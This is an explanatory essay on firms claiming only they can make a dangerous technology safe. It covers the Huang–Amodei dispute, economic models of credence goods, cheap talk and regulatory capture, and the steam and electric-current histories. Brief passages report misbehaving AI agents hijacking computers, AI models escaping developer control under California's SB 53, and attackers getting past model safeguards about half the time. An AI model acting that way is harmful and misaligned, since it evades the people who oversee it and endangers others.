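# Claims that only a technology's maker can make it safe: historical precedents and how to assess them in AI

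## What is claimed when a maker says only it can make a technology safe?

An exclusivity claim is the claim that a technology is dangerous and that the public can trust only its maker, or a few makers, to control it. It is partly a factual claim about hazards and skill, and partly a political claim about who may build, sell or inspect the technology. Companies that build dangerous technologies have often made this argument, and versions of it appear in the history of steam engines, electric power, telephones, medicines and nuclear energy. The claim is now made about artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable systems also publish some of the most serious warnings about them.

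### The exchange between Huang and Amodei

In AI, a well-known wording of the claim comes from a critic, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. At a press briefing at the Viva Technology trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025, Huang was asked about Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had predicted that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) reports Huang's reasons for disagreeing. According to Huang, Amodei believes that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", that it is too expensive for anybody else to do, and that it is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang presented this as Amodei's case for Anthropic being the only company to build AI. Huang argued that safe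 development happens in the open, and that nobody should build AI in a "dark room" and then vouch for its safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Dario has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI." The spokesperson added that Dario Amodei had argued for a national transparency standard covering all AI developers, including Anthropic. The company gave the same answer to a second outlet, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* shows.

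Amodei answered in person on 30 July 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, told him that people like Huang say he thinks he is the only one who can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said he had never said anything like it. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, Kantrowitz then apologised in case he had Huang's words wrong, and Amodei told him they were correct, though they were a paraphrase. Nvidia responded by accusing Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

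The parties were arguing about two different claims. Huang spoke in Paris about who *should* build AI. Anthropic's spokesperson denied a claim about who *can* build it safely, and so did Amodei at first, because Kantrowitz had framed the question that way. Later in the podcast, Amodei denied what Huang had alleged, saying that nothing he had ever said resembled the idea that Anthropic should be the only company to build the technology. It is also unclear how much Huang meant to attribute to Amodei. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Rebuts Anthropic CEO’s Dire Prediction of AI Taking Jobs* (2025), Huang objected at the briefing that Amodei's position would *imply* that Anthropic should be the sole developer. On that account, the claim was Huang's inference, which is much weaker than a report of what Amodei said.

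### Four steps

Much of the confusion clears once the exclusivity claim is split into its parts:

1. **Danger.** The technology can do serious harm.
2. **Control.** Someone can keep that harm to an acceptable level.
3. **Superiority.** This maker controls the harm better than others do.
4. **Exclusion.** Others should therefore not build the technology, or should build it only under restrictions.

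Each of these claims can hold while the next fails. Suppose a firm called Calder sells a fertiliser that sometimes explodes in storage. If no coating or handling rule prevents the explosions, there is danger without control, and Calder has no better claim to sell the fertiliser than anyone else. If a coating prevents nearly all of them, but Calder's bags and a competitor's explode equally rarely, there is control without superiority. If one in a million of Calder's bags explodes, compared with two in a million of the competitor's, Calder is the safer maker. That still does not justify excluding the competitor, because a rule requiring everyone to use Calder's coating would bring the competitor to the same rate and leave buyers with two suppliers.

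Each step also needs its own kind of evidence, and proof of danger is the easiest to mistake for proof of the rest.

Amodei and Huang differ mainly about how great the danger is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Huang grants that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, but puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Saying that AI "is dangerous" therefore settles little until someone says how dangerous. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, offers one threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious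 injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (text at Counsel Stack, a legal research site). The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or grave crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that people could find publicly elsewhere in much the same form.

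Makers most often attach conditions to their position when it concerns control. Amodei said on the podcast that he saw no evidence that nobody can control AI, but that he would call for slowing down a lot if models got a few years ahead and the methods for steering them had not improved. He called for a slower pace in September 2026. Outside evidence on control is mixed. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were getting better at training models to resist attack, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past the safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

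Superiority does not strictly depend on control. A maker can handle a hazard better than anyone else and still handle it badly, so "we are the safest" may be true but of little comfort. The safest maker also may not reduce the total danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding idea as lowering the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. This is harder to check than a comparison with competitors. Amodei concedes that although his plan of leading by example works better for a company in front, such a company also speeds up the field.

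The case for excluding others has to show that exclusion would work better than alternatives such as common standards, outside inspection, or publication of the safer method. In Paris, Huang drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. According to PYMNTS, he argued that if AI really is so dangerous, it should be opened to the world so that many people can examine it, not left in one company's hands. Whether that would make AI safer is an empirical question that the danger alone cannot settle.

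### Weaker and wider versions

Makers most often make a comparative claim, which is weaker than the exclusivity claim. It holds only that one maker handles the danger better than the others would, so it covers at most the first three steps and omits exclusion. Amodei made such a claim in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, when he said that Anthropic had a good history of sticking to its commitments and contrasted this with the behaviour of some other companies. He also acknowledged that the others sometimes do something great and Anthropic follows. Comparative claims are ordinary in business and not sinister, as when a carmaker advertises its brakes. But a listener who already believes the danger is enormous may add the exclusion step without being prompted.

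Amodei has warned against relying on the comparison. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, describes him asking a conference audience that September to imagine a company that believes it has the car industry's best safety record when another carmaker has an incident, perhaps with its brakes. His advice was "let's look at our own record".

Claims also differ in whom they favour. A maker may speak for itself alone, for a small group of firms, or for the firms of one country or alliance, and denying one of these claims does not rule out the others. In his September plan, Amodei asks every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. He also asks the leading companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic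 governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The plan does not reserve AI for Anthropic, but it does give firms in democratic countries a special place. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first and that the United States should maintain export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

So Amodei defends an exclusion step for countries but denies defending one for companies. The distinction is real, but Huang's side still has something to complain about, since Nvidia sells the chips in question.

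### Terms from the AI debate

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. That level rises as models improve, but SB 53 uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later modifications. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law applies to a small group of firms but doesn't bar anyone from developing frontier models. It requires more of the largest companies than of their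 smaller competitors, which is roughly the reverse of what an exclusivity claim would support.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", although, as Amodei pointed out on the podcast, downloading the weights does not let anyone read the model's workings as a programmer reads source code. The exclusion step matters most for these models. A company that keeps its weights private can turn away a customer, watch for misuse and tighten its safeguards later, but it loses most of this control if it publishes them. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, summarised the February 2026 edition of Bengio's review as finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. In late 2025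 the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a closed developer that holds back a dangerous ability probably gains months of protection, unless something also holds back the open models.

*Restricted release* means giving a model only to chosen users, or releasing it in stages, for stated safety reasons. Anthropic did this in 2026 with its Mythos model, citing the risk of cyberattacks. The practice is a small, temporary form of exclusion that applies to users of one company's product. It does not stop another company from building an equivalent.

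A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and safety tests at release. Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its own system cards, covering capabilities, safety evaluations and the safeguards on the released model. The main public evidence for developers' claims about danger and control therefore comes from the developers themselves. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examined eight release documents and their accompanying policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and noted that the evidence that matters most to a release decision may stay inside the company. Amodei made a similar point in his September essay about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

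### What makers say and what critics attribute to them

Few makers assert all four steps outright. Amodei asserts danger, control with conditions and, in places, superiority, but his public statements point against excluding other companies. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2025). In August 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him in favour of rules that would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Other people attribute the exclusion step to him. A profile in Kantrowitz's Big Technology noted that some see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition.

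Such an attribution may still be correct, since a company can want an outcome it never announces, and a policy can drive out competitors whatever its sponsors intend. But a critic who supplies the exclusion step has to argue for it, for instance by showing that a particular rule would drive out competitors. The company's warnings about danger are not enough evidence, because they are equally consistent with wanting everybody inspected or slowed down.

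By autumn 2026 Huang had shifted his criticism from Amodei's position to his motives. In a television interview that September he said that people who warn of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he did not know what those reasons were. On 29 September he and other technology executives questioned Amodei about the warnings over lunch at the White House. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*. A charge about motive is harder to test than a charge about words, which can be checked against a transcript, because sincere and insincere makers may have reason to say exactly the same thing.

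## Why might a maker say this whether or not it is true?

The simplest explanation is that the maker is being honest, since it may know the hazard better than anyone else. It has run the tests, seen the failures and hired the specialists, while outsiders depend largely on what it tells them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a similar argument from supporters of private oversight for frontier AI, who say that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the companies building them. A knowledgeable and well-meaning maker would warn the public and might sincerely believe that less careful firms should stay out, but most listeners cannot check that belief by examining the product.

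### Safety that buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Clothes are search goods, because a shopper can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast both with credence goods. With these, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge the purchase even afterwards. Darby and Karni introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), and the standard example is car repair.

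*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how a mechanic can cheat a customer by doing too little, doing more than the car needs, or doing a small job and charging for a large one. Similarly, a technology's maker may install too few safeguards, urge restrictions that the hazard does not warrant, or take credit for precautions it never took.

Some evidence supports such worries. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. One remedy is to separate the diagnosis from the sale, as countries do when they stop doctors from owning pharmacies. A company that tells the public how dangerous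 a technology is, and then offers itself as the safe supplier, has a similar conflict of interest to a doctor who owns a pharmacy.

Competition does not reliably solve the problem. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition keeps experts honest only under certain conditions, including that customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled customers who differ in patience and in the cost of searching, and who cannot assess the service before or after buying it. They found no equilibrium free of fraud.

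Safety against rare disasters is harder to judge than a car repair, because the car's owner can at least check that it starts. Suppose one plant design has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first will get through ten years without a disaster about 90% of the time, and the second about 99%. An observer can therefore learn very little from a clean ten-year record about which design is running, although one is ten times as dangerous.

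*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI. It compares buyers of complex machine-learning models to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software. Buyers could wait and count the failures, but some may be irreversible. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) adds that users can usually observe a model's price and speed, but its reliability and the cost of its errors often remain partly hidden even after use.

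Professional outsiders can check a company's safety claims somewhat better than ordinary buyers can. Still, Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, concluded that people outside the leading AI companies have no dependable way to check what those companies say about safety and security. Evaluators also rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they test. Even a repeatable test may not support the conclusion a company draws from it. *Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural tests can prove, calls a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

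### When words cost nothing

If outsiders cannot check the product, they have to decide how far to trust the maker's word. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when it affects the speaker only through how listeners respond. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that must assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

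The claim "We are the safest maker" resembles Sally's second case. Almost any maker would like the public to believe it, whether or not it is true, so hearing a maker say it should barely change anyone's view of how safe that maker is.

Statements about *how much* danger there is can carry more information, since a maker may want to exaggerate somewhat without causing panic. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in such cases a biased speaker can in effect report only the range in which the truth lies, and that talk becomes more informative, in a precise sense, as the speaker's and listener's preferences come closer together.

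For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 1 and the public considers every level equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the true level, and the maker wants them 0.1 higher. The public cannot trust exact reports, because a maker that found a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. If the public subtracted 0.1, the maker would add another 0.1. But the public can trust a vaguer report, in which the maker says only "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public then sets precautions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the maker wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by switching. It prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

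Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, gives the general rule for this case. If *b* is the bias and θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the boundaries between ranges, then θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*. With a bias of 0.02, up to five distinct messages are possible. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one is possible and the public learns nothing. In the two-message example, "high" covers 70% of the scale, so a maker with a stake in the outcome can raise a truthful alarm and still leave the public unsure whether the danger is moderate or extreme.

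A company selling to nervous customers also usually wants them to think its product is less dangerous than it is. A maker that claims only it can make a technology safe can do both, exaggerating the hazard in other firms' hands and understating it in its own.

Some statements are believable even when the speaker has something to sell. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one but does not care which. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the buyer can believe the ranking, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a company's ranking of two hazards may be more credible than its account of how bad both are, if it does not care which one the public worries about. Wolitzky cautions that such results may not hold if what the speaker wants changes slightly.

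*Cheap Talk*, an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, notes that listeners can learn more by talking with the speaker at greater length, consulting other experts or making contracts with the speaker. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so the theory is probably too pessimistic.

### What a safety rule can do for the firm that wants it

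A maker gains most from the exclusivity claim if the government acts on it. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He held that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms. Control over entry can be worth more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

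Producers tend to win these contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake, whereas consumers are many and poorly organised. Stigler took that reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). The term "regulatory capture" came from elsewhere. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses it.

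Stigler's most relevant example is the regulation of lorries. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. There was a good public reason for this, since heavy lorries damage roads, but railways were also losing freight to them. Lorries that served two or more railway stations competed with the railway. Texas and Louisiana capped their loads at 7,000 pounds but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries that served only one station, although a given load wears the road equally in both cases.

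Stigler then compared the states statistically and found that limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were better, and where lorries threatened the railways less because the average rail haul was longer. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries. For six-wheel lorries, the length of rail hauls still had a clear effect, but the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. So the publicly stated concern about roads was real, at least for the smaller vehicles, but the railways' interest also shaped the rules.

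Stigler's general claim is too strong, and another ProMarket essay, on the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also found that politics can favour small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. In a milder version of the theory, reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

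*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and regulators who know less than the industry does. This gap in knowledge is also an honest maker's reason for speaking up. A government that needs the maker's knowledge has to consult the maker, which gives the maker a chance to promote its own interests.

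A firm can benefit even from a rule that costs it money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply, often at a loss, to drive others out. Raising competitors' costs requires neither low prices nor large cash reserves, and it can be profitable even if the competitors stay in business, since a firm with higher costs usually sells less. They noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. They also cited an industry-wide wage agreement that raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

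Suppose a new safety rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a firm that brings in $10 billion a year, but 50% for one that brings in $100 million, which few businesses could survive.

The large firm is still $50 million worse off, so it gains overall only if the rule brings it more than $50 million in extra profit. That depends on what happens to the small firms. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a small firm that pays it and stays in business has little reason to raise its prices or sell less. In that case, the large firm has lost $50 million and gained nothing. Early theory concentrated on costs that do vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. If the rule drives small firms out, the large firm may win their customers. At a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales,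 it needs $250 million in new sales to break even, which equals the total sales of two and a half small firms. Alternatively, weaker competition may let it raise prices. If it loses no customers, an increase of just over 0.5% is enough for it to come out ahead.

Under Salop and Scheffman's general condition, the strategy is profitable if the price the large firm can charge at its current output rises by more than its average cost. This is most likely when customers have no substitute to switch to. If they would abandon the product at the slightest price increase, the large firm gains nothing.

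The details of a rule can determine whether it favors large or small companies. A revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53 spares small developers the extra duties it places on large ones. By contrast, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) designs rules that make providers prove their own compliance, and acknowledges that such rules may raise the cost of entry and entrench well-resourced incumbents. A rule that harms competitors is not necessarily bad, however. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that buyers may benefit even at a higher price if the product becomes worth more to them, as a safer product might.

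### Sincere allies and alarmed critics

Firms seldom campaign for such rules alone. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, described joining the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 and finding, to his surprise, that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some feared that he would get rid of them. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers do so because the laws remove legal competition for their illegal sales that day. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer.

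The Baptists provide a public argument that the bootleggers could not make for themselves, and they may be right about drink whether or not the bootleggers profit. But the profits do affect the form of the rule. A bootlegger wants legal bars shut on Sunday and has no interest in a law that reduces drinking in general, so the details of a proposal can be better evidence of its backers' motives than their speeches. One company may contain both groups, with safety researchers who want a licensing rule because they fear an accident and executives who want it because a smaller competitor could not get a licence.

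Critics can help a maker even if they don't want the same rule, or any rule. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his argument that even critics often exaggerate a technology's power, because that makes its dangers look larger. For example, a critic who warns that a company's software can control minds is also telling potential advertisers that the software works.

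*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, discusses emotion recognition software, which is supposed to read people's feelings from their faces or voices. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The paper objects that this worry accepts the manufacturers' claim that the software can assess emotions at all. A ban covering only protests would also leave people unprotected in hiring and other criminal investigations, and the publicity might speed up sales for those uses.

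A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, extended the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe. According to a summary at NEPC, an education-policy centre, Vinsel later urged researchers to study harms that people already suffer, and complained that they prefer whichever emerging technology is most hyped. The advice is sensible when a product does not work but less useful when it does, because a critic who accurately describes a real ability is reporting it, even if the maker enjoys the publicity. Judging whether a warning is criti-hype therefore requires testing what the technology can do.

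### How much a motive should count

A maker's motive to warn weakens its warning as evidence, and probability can show by how much. Suppose that before the maker says anything, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. The maker benefits from being thought powerful, so it would probably warn in either case, with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 300, and the maker warns in 270 of them. It is not real in the other 700, and the maker warns in 420 of those. The danger is therefore real in 270 of the 690 situations with a warning, so hearing one should raise the listener's belief from 30% to about 39%.

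Now suppose the warning hurts the maker, perhaps because it means withdrawing a profitable product. The maker gives such warnings less often, with a probability of 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. The same 1,000 situations produce 150 true warnings and 35 false ones, so belief in the danger rises to about 81%. The warning is much stronger evidence than before because it is 10 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, up from 1.5 times. Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal.

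When a maker usually warns of danger, its silence can be stronger evidence than its warnings. In the first case, the maker is silent about only 30 of the 300 real dangers and 280 of the 700 unreal ones, so its silence should lower a listener's belief that a danger is real from 30% to about 10%.

Test results are better evidence than a maker's word, but the maker's motives can still affect them through the choice of test. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full outcome. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which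 is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty. This happens even though the prosecutor never lies and the judge reasons correctly. A developer that designs its own safety tests has some of the same freedom, even if it publishes every result.

A maker's motive to warn is not in itself evidence that the warning is false. If the maker were certain to warn whether or not the danger was real, the warning would be uninformative, and a listener who thought the danger 30% likely should still think so. Belief should fall only if the maker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one, and a profit motive alone seldom implies that. Reassurances should be discounted in the same way when they come from anyone who profits from them, including companies that sell chips to AI developers. A listener who discounts both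 sides is back at 30% and needs evidence about the hazard itself to revise that estimate.

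## When have makers used safety to attack rival products?

In steam engines, electric lighting and prescription painkillers, a company or people close to it warned that a competing product was dangerous. The danger was real in all three cases. It is harder to determine whether the company's own product solved the problem, and who eventually found a solution.

### High-pressure steam

James Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. The steam condensed in a separate vessel, and the partial vacuum this created provided most of the force on the piston. High-pressure engines, which the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick began building around 1800, relied on the pressure of the steam itself. They could be small and light enough for boats and locomotives, but a high-pressure boiler stores far more energy and releases it all at once if it bursts. Watt thought such engines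 too dangerous to use, although his own 1769 patent had covered engines driven by the force of steam alone.

Watt also had money at stake. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners for using their design, and Parliament had extended the patent to 1800. Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt* puts the dues on their pumping engines at £4,320 a year in 1782. High-pressure steam threatened the firm's business even after the patent lapsed. A family biography on Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, describes how Trevithick converted one of the firm's engines, at the Wheal Chance mine, to high-pressure boilers. A 1798 survey found that Cornish engines raised an average of about 17 million pounds of water one foot for each bushel of coal. By the 1830s the best Cornish engines, which used high-pressure steam, raised several times as much.

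The popular story that Boulton and Watt asked Parliament to outlaw high-pressure engines is best treated as unproven until someone produces a petition or bill that supports it. They did oppose a bill by another engineer, Jonathan Hornblower, in 1792. *Messrs Boulton & Watt*, their printed objections, survives in an English county archive and calls Hornblower's engine a "direct and palpable PLAGIARISM" of Watt's invention. Their argument was about property, and the archive's description mentions fuel savings and copying but not safety.

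There is better evidence that Boulton and Watt used safety to sway public opinion. In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed several men. Trevithick complained to a friend that the firm was doing its utmost, in newspapers and private letters, to spread a false account of the accident. He was not a neutral witness. He blamed the explosion on careless operation, but he changed the design, adding a second safety valve that the operator could not reach and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler overheated.

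The danger was clearest in the United States, where steamboats on the western rivers used high-pressure engines because they were cheap and light. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826 and that, by one estimate, 41% of all steamboats built up to then had been wrecked by explosions or other causes. Several other states followed, but the state laws covered only travel within each state, so they did little for boats that regularly crossed state lines.

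Researchers learned useful things about boiler explosions before lawmakers passed useful laws. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began a series of experiments on boilers with money from the US Treasury. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John Burke's classic history of the subject, describes the work. The investigators burst boilers on purpose and measured how iron weakens as it heats. They tested and rejected a popular theory that hydrogen forming inside the boiler caused explosions. They also found that the taps engineers used to check the water level gave unreliable readings, a danger because a boiler low on water can overheat.

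Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion aboard the *Moselle* at Cincinnati killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but gave inspectors no technical standard. A second law, in 1852, required pressure tests and licences for engineers, and created a federal inspection service. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a later statistical study of explosions, deaths and river traffic, found that the 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law, sharply reduced explosions at first. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and suggested that the government's research may have mattered more than its rules.

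Commercial interests remained under regulation. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a history of the inspection service, describes how the Treasury Department introduced a controversial patented device, the Evans Safety Guard, under the 1852 law. Even a safety rule from public officials can create a market for whoever owns the approved remedy.

In 1865, a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. The following year, a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured the boilers it inspected and so paid when its inspectors missed a defect. Even so, the company counted 365 boiler explosions across the country in 1897. After a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical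 Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code, published in 1915. Boiler makers, insurers and users all sat on the committee that drafted the code, and no single manufacturer controlled the result.

Watt's warning was sound, but industry solved the problem by making high-pressure steam safer, through better materials, gauges, inspections and common standards, rather than by adopting his preferred engine. This took about a century, and thousands of people died in the meantime. There was therefore a reasonable case in 1803 for holding back until boilers improved, but it gave no reason to trust Boulton and Watt in particular.

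### Alternating current

Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. Their competitor George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Alternating current had a commercial advantage because a device called a transformer could cheaply raise or lower its voltage. The power lost in a wire equals the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance. Delivering 10,000 watts at 100 volts takes 100 amperes, so a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms loses 1,000 watts. At 1,000 volts, the same power takes only 10 amperes, and the line loses 10 watts. Westinghouse could therefore send electricity through thin wires at high voltage to customers far from a power station, then lower the voltage near them. Edison's stations could economically serve only a small area around them.

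High voltage also made the system dangerous. *A Warning*, an Edison Electric Light Company pamphlet usually dated to early 1888, promoted direct current and reprinted reports of horrific deaths from high-voltage alternating current. According to the Henry Ford museum, which catalogues the pamphlet under 1887, it also attacked alternating current's backers, who company officials believed had misled investors. The company accused Westinghouse and others of misrepresenting the facts about incandescent lighting.

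That summer Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, joined the campaign against alternating current. At Columbia College in New York, he gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts, which it survived, and then killed it with alternating current at about 300 volts. In December he killed two calves and a horse with alternating current at Edison's laboratory. In a letter to the *New York Post* that month, Westinghouse objected that a report of the experiment was likely to mislead the public and injure "very extensive vested interests", which included his own.

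In a letter to the *New York Times* of 18 December 1888, Brown denied "emphatically" that he worked or had ever worked for Edison, though he mentioned his experiments in "Mr. Edison's laboratory" in the same letter. He challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which each man would take a shock from the current he favoured, at the same voltage and for the same time. In a circular that month, he offered correspondents printed material against what he called the "executioner's current" and asked them to report local deaths from electric lighting. Such reports could establish that a hazard existed, but not which system killed more people for the amount of light it supplied, because nobody was collecting cases in which no one died.

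New York had decided in 1888 to replace hanging with electrocution, and Brown campaigned for the state to use equipment made by his opponent, Westinghouse. In an April 1889 letter to Westinghouse, Brown cited the state's choice of that equipment as evidence that alternating current was unsafe, which was circular because he had lobbied for the choice. He also cited an alleged admission by a Westinghouse electrician that the current had killed at least three men. In May he wrote to Edison that his work had led the state to buy three Westinghouse alternating-current dynamos for executions. He asked Edison for suggestions about a further test and promised him a copy of the results. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters stolen from Brown's office, which showed that he had received help from the Edison company and from Thomson-Houston, another electrical firm. The state carried out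 its first electrocution in August 1890, and the prisoner, William Kemmler, survived the first jolt.

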